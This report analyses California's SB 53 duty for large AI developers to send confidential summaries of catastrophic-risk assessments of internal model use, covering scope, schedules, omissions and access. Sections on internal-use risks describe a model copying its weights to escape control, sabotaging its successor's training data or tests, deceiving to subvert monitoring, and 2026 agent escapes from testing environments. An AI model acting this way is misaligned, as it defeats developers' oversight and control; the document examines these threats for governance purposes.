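# California's confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal AI use under SB 53

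## Internal use of frontier models and the law that covers it

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their most powerful models. Each developer files with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, created this requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its cybersecurity arm, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), hosts the filing portal on the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

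Developers submit the summaries confidentially, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask to see state documents. People outside the companies and the state therefore cannot know what a filed summary contains, how long it is or how candid it is. They have to infer this from the statute's wording and earlier drafts, what the state says about the submission channel, what the same companies publish on the subject, and the work of outside reviewers and researchers. A developer that has published an account of its internal risks is unlikely to send the state a contradictory one, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them. It is much harder to tell whether the state's version contains more or less than the public one.

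### What developers use their own models for

An AI company is usually the first user of the models it builds. Its staff use them to write code, help with research, generate training data for later models, evaluate those models, and maintain the computing systems that support this work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls these "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. It gives two examples from company announcements. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic's staff made wide use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, during the later stages of its development.

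Besides research, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions content moderation, analysis of users' behaviour and tuning of the algorithms that decide what people see online as internal uses. One of its examples is Elon Musk's announcement that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, would go through every post and video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Only the company operates the model in this case, but its use affects the public.

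It is unclear whether SB 53 covers that sort of use, because the Legislature didn't define "internal use". Researchers differ on what should count. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively inside the company that made it. Charnock and colleagues think this leaves out too much, since a model sold to the public may also do safety-critical work in-house, so they base their definition on the task. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) include unreleased models, as well as released models that staff have with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The statute refers to internal use of the developer's "frontier models" and makes no exception for models already on the market, so the broader definitions seem to fit the text better.

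### Why internal use carries its own risks

Internal use differs from customer use mainly in what the model can access. A model used inside the company may be able to run code on the developer's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Kwon and Casper add that it may read proprietary code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Delaney and colleagues extend the list to the safety evaluation pipelines, the security controls and the model weights, which are the numerical parameters that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

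A model that misbehaved in such a position could copy its own weights out of the company and escape its developer's control. It could also tamper with its successor by slipping bad examples into the training data it writes or skewing the tests it grades. Delaney and colleagues warn that this kind of sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. An employee with the same access might also steal a model or use it to cause harm.

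Staff also work with versions that the public never gets. A "helpful-only" model complies with any request, because it lacks the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous ones. Such a model is useful for testing dangerous capabilities, since refusals would hide what it can do. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic measured how much a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview helped people with a virology protocol. But a malicious employee could do more harm with that snapshot than with the version on sale.

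Outsiders can't easily judge any of this. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and reporters write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, and it can go on for months before release. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. The gap has sometimes been shorter. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, though staff may have had it for longer. The gap could widen again if companies grow reluctant to sell their competitors a model that speeds up AI research.

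Internal use is less risky than release in some respects. The users are employees the company knows, working in an environment it controls, whereas a terrorist could subscribe to a released model. Delaney and colleagues also think an internal model would be no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Kwon and Casper's best argument for caring about internal use anyway is that a company's use of its models for research shapes which products it can release later, and how soon, so the public has a stake in models it may never use.

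### Which models, developers and risks count

SB 53 defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an older model can become a frontier model through further training. A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must submit the internal-use summary.

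The summary concerns one class of danger, which the Legislature called **catastrophic risk**. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, whether in developing, storing, using or deploying it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

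- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

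SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only partly covers the dangers of internal use. A model that copies its weights out of the company has evaded its developer's control, but the definition covers the escape only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale the law specifies. Sabotaged safety research fits the definition even less well, because any harm would come from a later model, and someone at the company has to decide whether such an indirect risk is "foreseeable and material".

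The definition of catastrophic risk does not clearly cover all misuse by a malicious employee. If an employee gets a helpful-only model to help make a biological weapon, the weapons clause applies. If the employee personally directs the model through a huge cyberattack, it is hard to see which clause applies, because the cyberattack clause requires that no human meaningfully supervise the model, and the control clause requires that the model evade its developer's or user's control. Delaney and colleagues count large-scale cyberattacks by insiders among the main harms that reports on internal use should address, but on a literal reading of the definition, a developer could leave them out.

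### The likely filers

Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 has no registration mechanism for identifying which companies owe a summary, whereas New York's otherwise similar RAISE Act requires developers to register. Outsiders therefore have to infer which companies are covered from the law's two thresholds, of which the revenue test is easier to apply. Google and Meta far exceed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are widely reported to have revenues in the billions. xAI probably passes regardless of its own sales, because the test counts the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control, and Musk also controls SpaceX.

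The evidence on computing power is weaker. It is firmest for OpenAI and xAI, but even for them it consists of third-party estimates. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from those two companies, and that other major developers would likely cross it soon.

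Anthropic, Google and Meta are also probable filers, but the evidence is weaker. All three, like OpenAI, run AI agents internally and gave the evaluation nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This establishes internal use, but not that any of those models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The case that they have crossed that threshold rests on the 2025 forecast and the year of further development since, rather than on compute figures, though it would be surprising if all three were still below it.

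The law does not cover some developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins gave the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were below the law's threshold, even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The law's coverage may also change. The California Department of Technology invites comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and it must make its first recommendations on them by 1 January 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Singer as lead writer, still listed which companies to cover among California's design choices.

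### The four channels

SB 53 obliges developers to disclose information in four ways, and the internal-use summary is the narrowest of them.

| Channel | Who owes it | What triggers it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | A standing duty, with a review at least once a year and publication of material changes within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website |
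| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, on the developer's website |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident, with 15 days to report | Cal OES, exempt from public records requests |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES, confidentially |

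Incident reports overlap only partly with the summaries. The form asks whether an incident was associated with internal use, but the threshold for reporting is high. A critical safety incident is one of four events: unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception is the only one that requires no actual harm, but it must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would include events like that year's escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic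 agents from their testing environments.

On 18 November 2026, the governor recommended wider incident reporting, among other changes (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the reporting window would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. These were proposals for legislation when he released them, and the 15-day rule still applied.

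Each developer's public framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For a released model, the transparency report also gives the public a summary of the results. The duty to publish that report begins when the developer deploys the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. No transparency report is therefore required for a model that stays inside the company or goes out only to testers. Unless the developer chooses to publish more, its findings about the risks of using such a model go only to Cal OES.

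## What a developer must send, and when

One sentence of SB 53, section 22757.12(d), requires each large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from its internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The Legislature did not define "summary", "assessment", "internal use" or "reasonable", so each developer must work out what most of the sentence requires.

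### What counts as a summary

SB 53 does not list what the internal-use summary must contain, as it does for incident reports and transparency reports. An incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. In a transparency report, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

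Delaney and colleagues conclude that this clause leaves developers "significant discretion" over the contents of a summary. Kwon and Casper point out that the clause gives the state no right to the evaluation data, the details of the methods or the raw incident logs behind a summary. A developer could comply by sending either a single page of conclusions or fifty pages of test results and counterarguments.

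A summary of an assessment probably has to include the results. Most people would expect it to include the assessment's conclusion, and the Legislature directed that the Act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A developer's lawyers could still try to narrow the duty further, because the Legislature listed "assessments" and "the results of those assessments" separately in the clause on transparency reports but mentioned only the assessment in the clause on internal use. On a very strict reading, a developer could tell Cal OES which tests it ran and leave out the results.

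### Whether a developer that made no assessment owes anything

Because the duty covers "any" assessment, a developer that made five can't choose to summarize only the most flattering one. The word also makes the duty conditional, since the sentence doesn't require a developer to assess its internal use. Paraphrases tend to omit this condition. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes developers as reporting "their assessment" on a recurring basis, as if there will always be one.

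If a developer made no assessment in a given quarter, then on the plain words of the clause it has nothing to summarise and does not have to send anything. One could instead read "every three months" as requiring a filing each quarter regardless, in which case the developer would send its latest assessment again. Even on that reading, a developer that had never made an assessment would have nothing to send.

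The pressure to make assessments comes from the rules on the public framework. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Developers must also follow their own frameworks, and failing to do so is itself a violation. So a developer whose framework promised an assessment of every model before wide internal use would break the law by skipping one, even if it owed Cal OES no summary.

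How much this covers depends on what the developer promised in its framework, for which the Legislature set no minimum standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the public disclosures as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A framework under which the company assesses only models that pass some capability threshold might well be lawful, and it would produce no assessment in a quarter without such a model. A framework with no assessment of internal use at all would be harder to defend, because the Legislature required developers to describe how they approach such assessments. The company would also have to publish this position on its website.

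Kwon and Casper criticise the Legislature for leaving "extensively" undefined. The word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how deeply they have built it into other systems or how much they rely on its output. Kwon and Casper treat extensive use as the threshold for regulatory obligations, but this doesn't seem right for the summaries, because the word appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision and not in the clause on summaries. If a developer assesses the catastrophic risk of a small trial by ten employees, it must send a summary of that assessment. The vagueness still matters indirectly, because a developer that decides its use is not yet extensive may skip the review that would have given it something to summarise.

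A developer might also try to avoid sending a summary by relying on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes only risks that are "foreseeable and material". If it investigated a danger and found it immaterial, it could claim that it had not assessed a catastrophic risk. If this argument worked, developers could withhold reassuring findings, which are probably the most common kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, concludes overall that catastrophic risks remain low. Other wording in SB 53 counts against the argument. The provision telling Cal OES to set up the submission channel refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which includes assessments that find little potential. Anthropic used the same phrase when it endorsed the bill.

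A developer with nothing to summarise does not have to tell Cal OES so. If a quarter passes without a filing, the company may have made no assessment, chosen a longer schedule or broken the law. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to send at least a brief report on any model above the compute threshold, even one that is no riskier than the models they already sell. They say a routine quarterly report could largely reaffirm the previous one. Following this advice would make a missing filing easier to interpret, but the clause does not clearly require it.

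### Which uses are internal

The duty covers released models as well as unreleased ones, because the clause makes no exception for models already on the market. The Legislature could have written a narrower rule, as it did in the list of framework topics, which refers to security for "unreleased model weights". The broad reading also makes sense as policy. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns it doesn't matter whether customers can also use the model, because the danger depends on how much autonomy the company gives the model and what controls surround it.

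Some companies may nonetheless read the duty more narrowly. Anthropic paraphrased it as covering "internally-deployed models", a term that Kwon and Casper reserve for systems available only inside the company. Under the statute's wording, an engineer who has the commercial version of a model write code for a training run is also using a frontier model internally. The developer would owe a summary of any assessment it made of the catastrophic risk from such use.

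Training is harder to classify. In the definition of catastrophic risk, the Legislature listed a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and presumably it meant something different by each word. On that reading, training a model is development, and keeping its weights on a server is storage. An assessment only of the risk that hackers steal stored weights would fall outside the summaries, although the public framework has to cover the company's security practices. But a finished model that writes training data for its successor, or grades the successor's answers, is being used, even though the purpose is development. Charnock and colleagues count both tasks as internal use.

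It is less clear whether testing the model itself counts as internal use. The separate mention of "development" suggests that testing a model before putting it to work is not yet use, and Kwon and Casper draw a similar line between building a system and operating it. On the other hand, someone who runs a model to see what it can do is using it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Legislature also excluded access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" from its definition of deployment, but wrote no such exclusion for internal use.

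Whether testing counts as internal use matters because agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 escaped from their testing environments. A developer that classed all testing as development could leave that kind of risk out of its summaries. Kwon and Casper explain that a clear rule is difficult because the same run can do useful work for the company and produce data for improving the model. A wide exemption for research would let companies relabel ordinary operations as research, while a narrow one would burden harmless experiments. The better reading is probably that testing counts at least when the model can act on real systems, since the dangers are then much the same as when it does paid work. Courts don't have to accept this reading, and a developer could reasonably disagree with it.

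### False statements and omissions

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to confidential summaries because the Legislature did not limit the ban to published statements. It extends to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

The law makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that reports a low risk of sabotage because a flaw in its tests hid the problem would probably have a defence if the tests were competent by the standards of the time. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe but had no sensible basis for that belief would not have one.

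The rule is less effective against summaries that say little. If a developer tells Cal OES that it monitors its internal agents but omits that staff recently found a way around the monitoring, the statement could be misleading. But if it truthfully writes only that it assessed the risk and judged it low, the summary may not be misleading. Kwon and Casper add that SB 53 has no mechanism for checking a summary against what happens inside the company. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators can later hold their published frameworks against them. This argument seems more convincing for lies than for omissions.

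SB 53's redaction clause applies only when a developer "publishes documents". It lets the developer redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law. The clause does not cover the internal-use summary, because the developer sends it to Cal OES without publishing it.

A confidential summary is not necessarily fuller than a redacted public document. Under the redaction clause, a developer that redacts a public document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the full version for five years. A developer drafting a summary can leave the material out instead. Cal OES would then see no redaction marks and get no explanation, and the clause would not require the developer to keep a fuller version. Summaries may also omit federal work, because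 the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

A developer that fails to send a required summary, or makes a prohibited false statement in one, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

### The schedule

A developer must send a summary every three months unless it specifies another schedule and notifies Cal OES in writing. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to approve the change. The new schedule must be "reasonable", but the law sets no maximum interval. Filing every four months would be easy to defend, but filing yearly would be much harder because a model can go from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks.

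The clause ends "with written updates, as appropriate". The more natural reading is that the developer must tell Cal OES when it changes its schedule, because the words directly follow the reference to communicating the schedule. They could also mean that the developer must update a summary between filings when something important changes. Under either reading, "as appropriate" leaves much to the developer's judgement.

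SB 53 does not set a date for the first filing, a period that each filing must cover, or a deadline for sending a summary once an assessment is complete. So a company could finish an assessment the day after it files and wait three months to send the summary without breaking any explicit rule.

Kwon and Casper doubt that quarterly filings can keep up with internal models, which companies can change without waiting for a release. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then every day through February fine-tunes it, gives it new tools and changes how staff work with it. By March its capabilities may be quite different. The company can also split one assessed model into several variants that develop separately. The clause on summaries doesn't require a new assessment when this happens, so an on-time March filing could describe the January system.

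A schedule tied to events would fix some of this. Charnock and colleagues propose that a company report whenever its internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They concede that fixed dates are easier to enforce, and that event triggers depend on the company to notice and admit its own changes. A developer could probably adopt their combination under SB 53, since the 90-day limit would keep it within the default. It is more doubtful that a promise to report "whenever we think it necessary" would count as a schedule.

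A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary isn't tied to the start of internal use in this way, so a company may use a new model on its own code and servers without telling the state beforehand. The first filing that covers the model may come months later.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

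For example, Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April. Early signs in training had led Anthropic to expect a very capable model. Before giving it to staff widely, the company arranged a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) for the first time. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not do damage when it interacted with internal infrastructure.

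Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity. This release still appears to count as deployment under SB 53, because the partners are third parties and their main purpose is to secure their own software, not to evaluate the model. Assuming the model is above the compute threshold, Anthropic owed a transparency report by the time the partners got access. The law allows a developer to publish that report as part of a system card. Giving the model to outside testers, including government organisations, did not trigger the reporting requirement.

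Anthropic's filing dates determine whether Cal OES was due to hear about the model in the six weeks before the announcement. If the company counted three months from the day the law took effect, a filing would have been due around 1 April, six days before the announcement. If it instead filed on 15 February and waited 91 days, the next filing would have come on 17 May, 82 days after staff got the model and 40 days after the announcement.

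If a developer files every 91 days, on dates unrelated to its releases, the chance that a filing date falls within the 42 days a model stays internal is 42 divided by 91, or about 46%. The public announcement is therefore slightly more likely than not to come before the next filing. The chance drops to about 23% if the developer files twice a year, or if it files quarterly but keeps the model internal for only three weeks. A model that stays internal for six months, as GPT-4 did before SB 53 existed, will always be internal on at least one quarterly filing date.

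A date inside the window would not guarantee that Cal OES learned much, because there must also be an assessment of catastrophic risk to summarize. Anthropic's 24-hour review is the obvious candidate, but it was meant to prevent damage to the company's own infrastructure. Such damage is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it could reach the law's thresholds for casualties or property damage. The law counts intangible property, so losing valuable code or data could contribute to the total. Anthropic could treat the review as an assessment of catastrophic risk or as an ordinary precaution against smaller accidents.

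If no filing date falls inside the window, a later filing can still cover it. The duty applies to the assessment, and the Legislature made no exception for models the developer has released. In the example above, the filing of 17 May would have to include any qualifying assessment from February or March that Anthropic had not yet summarised, as well as any new assessment of internal use after the announcement. Cal OES would get this information too late to act during those six weeks, but it might still learn about problems with early versions that the company chose not to publish.

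Other models never leave the company. Anthropic may never offer outsiders its helpful-only versions or the snapshots it saves during training, and a developer could keep a new model solely for its own research. No transparency report would be due for such a model, so the public might not find out that it exists. If the developer assessed the model once and then kept using and retraining it for a year, it could argue that it owed Cal OES only one summary.

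## Who may read the summaries

SB 53 has two rules on access to the internal-use summaries. Section 22757.13(b)(2) requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". Section 22757.13(f) exempts the summaries from the Public Records Act, so a member of the public can't demand one. The California Legislature did not say whether officials who don't handle the filings, such as the Attorney General, may read a summary.

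### The need-to-know rule

The phrase "need to know" comes from the handling of classified documents, where officials with sufficient rank or clearance may see a document only if they also need it for a task. By adding "specific", the Legislature presumably meant to exclude people with only a general interest in AI safety. It did not define the phrase, list acceptable purposes or name the person who decides.

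The rule is hard to apply because SB 53 gives Cal OES no task involving the summaries beyond receiving and protecting them. Whoever runs the system must have access. An analyst who wanted to compare the risks at two companies would need another reason for access, most likely the office's general work of preparing for disasters. That reason seems reasonable, but it is an inference.

It is also unclear whose "personnel" the Legislature meant. The natural reading is Cal OES's own staff, since Cal OES controls the files. However, the law on Cal-CSIC, as reproduced by FindLaw, uses the same word for members of the centre's Cyber Incident Response Team, who come from the "agencies, departments, and organizations" that belong to the centre. Contractors are another doubtful case, because SB 53 neither permits nor forbids hiring an outside expert to interpret a technical summary.

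An official who let the wrong person read a summary would face no penalty under SB 53, because its fines apply only to developers.

### How the summaries differ from incident reports

The Public Records Act exemption covers both the summaries and critical safety incident reports, but the Legislature gave Cal OES much more detailed instructions for the incident reports.

Under section 22757.13(d), Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The subdivision does not mention summaries. Cal OES is free to read them, and the need-to-know rule would make little sense if nobody did, but the agency has no explicit duty to read them.

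Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports and reports from whistleblowing employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but again omits the summaries. Before sending a report, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Sharing is optional, although CalMatters reported that the state "will" share incident reports with legislators and Newsom.

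From 1 January 2027, subdivision (g) requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on employees' disclosures. No official has to report on the summaries, or even on how many were received. The incident report could include some information about internal use, but only about incidents serious enough to meet the reporting threshold.

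### Whether silence on sharing means a ban

The best argument that the law bans sharing the summaries comes from comparing subdivisions (e) and (f). Subdivision (f), on public records, lists incident reports, summaries and employee reports, while subdivision (e), on sharing, omits the summaries. Lawyers often infer that drafters meant to leave out an item they named in a nearby provision. The need-to-know rule for the summaries strengthens the inference. If Cal OES needed express permission to share incident reports, which have no general need-to-know rule, it presumably needs permission to share the summaries too.

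But California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025), which the governor signed four days after SB 53, includes an explicit ban on sharing. It requires Cal-CSIC to write a "playbook" for exchanging information about AI-related cyber threats by 1 January 2027. Information on threats and defences that anyone shares under the playbook "shall not be transmitted or shared", except with state employees and contractors "approved as necessary to receive" it. SB 53 has no such sentence about summaries. This difference is some evidence that the Legislature did not intend an outright ban on sharing them, but it is not strong evidence, because a different legislator wrote the other bill for a different kind of information.

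The stated reason for secrecy also weighs against a complete ban on sharing the summaries. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature found that the information might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident "if disclosed to the public". Giving a summary to a state lawyer who must keep it confidential does not create that danger in the same way.

The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which, read literally, includes an incident report about an internal model. Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES to send that incident report to the Legislature, so the rule cannot keep every document it covers within Cal OES. A supporter of the ban could reply that subdivision (e) is an exception to the rule, and that there is no exception for the summaries. One could also read "any reports" more narrowly, because the phrase appears in the subdivision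 that sets up the channel for summaries.

Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505*, an exempt record stays exempt when an agency gives it to another governmental agency that agrees to keep it confidential. The head of the receiving agency must authorise in writing each person who may obtain the information. The section only protects the exemption and does not itself authorise sharing, so it can't override the need-to-know rule.

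SB 53's silence on sharing the summaries probably doesn't amount to a complete ban. Cal OES could defend showing one summary to a named official who needed it for a particular task, but would find it much harder to defend sending every summary to a list of agencies. A court could still read the silence as a complete ban, and a cautious lawyer at Cal OES might advise against any sharing until the Legislature settles the question.

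### The readers one by one

In the table below, "unaddressed" means that SB 53 neither grants nor expressly denies the reader access to a summary. The last column is legal inference.

| Reader | Status | What the law provides | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES staff | Expressly allowed with a specific need to know; otherwise barred | Section 22757.13(b)(2) | Cal OES decides who has a need |
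| Cal-CSIC's partner agencies | Unaddressed | SB 53 does not mention them | Membership is not a specific need, but a particular task might create one |
| The Governor | Unaddressed | Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES to send him incident reports | He can probably demand a summary under the state constitution |
| The Attorney General | Unaddressed | Sole power to sue over a deficient summary, with no stated right to see it | A suspected violation probably creates a specific need |
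| Department of Technology | Unaddressed | It must review the Act's definitions every year | Its need is weak, because the definitions depend on computing power and revenue |
| Legislators | Unaddressed | Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES to send them incident reports | A single member has no obvious need; a committee might try a subpoena |
| Federal bodies | Unaddressed | Subdivision (e) allows Cal OES to send them incident reports | Doubtful without a specific investigation or emergency |
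| Courts | Unaddressed | The exemption in (f) applies to public records requests | A judge could probably order disclosure, with limits |
| State Auditor | Expressly allowed by another law | The Government Code gives access to state agencies' records | The need-to-know rule probably gives way |
| The public | Barred | (f) removes the right to demand a summary, and (b)(2) limits access to personnel | A developer may still publish its own summary |

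### The agencies inside Cal-CSIC

Cal-CSIC exists largely to pass information between organisations, which makes it an odd host for a channel with a need-to-know rule. Its governing statute describes it as the "central organizing hub" of the state government's cybersecurity work. Besides Cal OES, the Legislature named 15 organisations that must have representatives there:

- state bodies: the Office of Information Security, the State Threat Assessment Center, the Highway Patrol, the Military Department, the Office of the Attorney General, the Health and Human Services Agency and the Department of Education;
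- public higher education: the University of California, the California State University and the California Community Colleges;
- an industry body: the California Utilities Emergency Association;
- federal agencies: the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard.

The director of Cal OES can add others. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* also describes the Department of Technology as part of the centre.

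These organisations do not necessarily all have access to the summaries. SB 53 makes Cal OES as a whole responsible for limiting access to people who need to know, and a representative of the utilities association has no evident need to read about sabotage risks at an AI company. Cal-CSIC's own statute also requires it to preserve "business confidentiality" when it shares information. Cal OES does not say on its portal page who reads the summaries.

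An emergency might change the answer for some members. Suppose a summary described a weakness in the controls on a company's internal AI agent, and a month later the agent attacked a California power company. A member of the Cyber Incident Response Team who worked for the Highway Patrol could then have a specific need for the summary. So could an FBI investigator working on the attack, but sharing the summary with the FBI would be riskier because California's exemption applies to the state's Public Records Act, and federal agencies answer records requests under a separate federal law.

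The Department of Technology has a weaker case for reading the summaries. It must consider "recent evidence and developments" and input from governmental entities when it makes its yearly recommendations on who counts as a frontier developer. Cal OES could help by describing general patterns in the filings without sharing the filings themselves. But with perhaps five companies filing, Cal OES would have difficulty describing a pattern without revealing which company it came from.

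### The Attorney General's access problem

Only the Attorney General can sue over a deficient or missing summary, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give the Attorney General a right to see the summaries. Cal OES holds them but can't sue, and it has no stated duty to read them or refer a deficient one to the Attorney General.

How much the Attorney General needs access to the summaries depends on the violation. If a company files nothing, the Attorney General mainly needs to know that, and Cal OES could say so without sharing any summaries. A missing filing wouldn't prove a violation, but it would be a reason to ask questions. If a company files something too thin to count as a summary, a lawyer has to read it. If a summary contains a false statement, the lawyer also has to compare the statement with what happened inside the company.

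A lawyer investigating a particular filing seems to have as clear a "specific need to know" as anyone outside Cal OES. But to show that need, the Attorney General's office would usually have to suspect something already, and the summary may be the only document that would raise the suspicion. The office's staff would detect more problems if they routinely screened every filing, but routine screening fits the wording of the rule less well.

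The Attorney General's office has a representative at Cal-CSIC for cybersecurity work, but nothing in the centre's statute gives that representative a general right to read Cal OES's files for enforcement.

Employees could alert the state to a misleading summary. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who gives the Attorney General information that the employee has "reasonable cause" to believe discloses a violation of the Act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who worked on a risk assessment would be well placed to notice if the company misdescribed it to the state. The company cannot use a contract to forbid the disclosure, and the employee can use an existing state whistleblower hotline. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

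But the Attorney General would then have the employee's account, while Cal OES would have the summary. Subdivision (e) lets the Attorney General send the employee's report to an appropriate state agency, which could include Cal OES. No equivalent provision explicitly lets Cal OES send the summary to the Attorney General, although that permission would matter most in this case. The two offices could probably still cooperate under the need-to-know rule.

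The Attorney General could also seek the developer's own copy. The need-to-know rule restricts Cal OES, not the company, and section 5 of SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", so the Attorney General keeps any existing powers to demand documents. Once a lawsuit had begun, the state could also request the summary through discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The summary could then help the state prove its case, but it would come too late to help the state identify grounds for suing.

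### The Governor and state auditors

The Governor has a stronger claim to a summary than SB 53 alone suggests. Article V, section 4 of the *California Constitution* (Justia) lets the Governor require executive agencies "to furnish information relating to their duties". Cal OES's duties include receiving and protecting the summaries, and a statute can't take away a constitutional power. A court might have to decide whether information about that duty includes the full text of a company's confidential filing. The Governor would be more likely to ask for a briefing. The need-to-know rule refers to access to "reports", so a briefing might comply with its wording, but one that repeated the contents in detail would defeat the rule's purpose.

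Outside Cal OES, the State Auditor, who examines how well California's agencies work, has the clearest right to read the summaries. Under section 8545.2 in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), the Auditor may examine and copy all records of any state agency "notwithstanding any other provision of law", a phrase legislators use to make one statute prevail over others that conflict with it. The California State Auditor's *About Us* describes the office's access as full and its independence from the executive branch as a legal requirement. An audit could establish whether Cal OES reads the summaries, who has opened them and whether they are useful, even if the published findings had to omit the companies' secrets.

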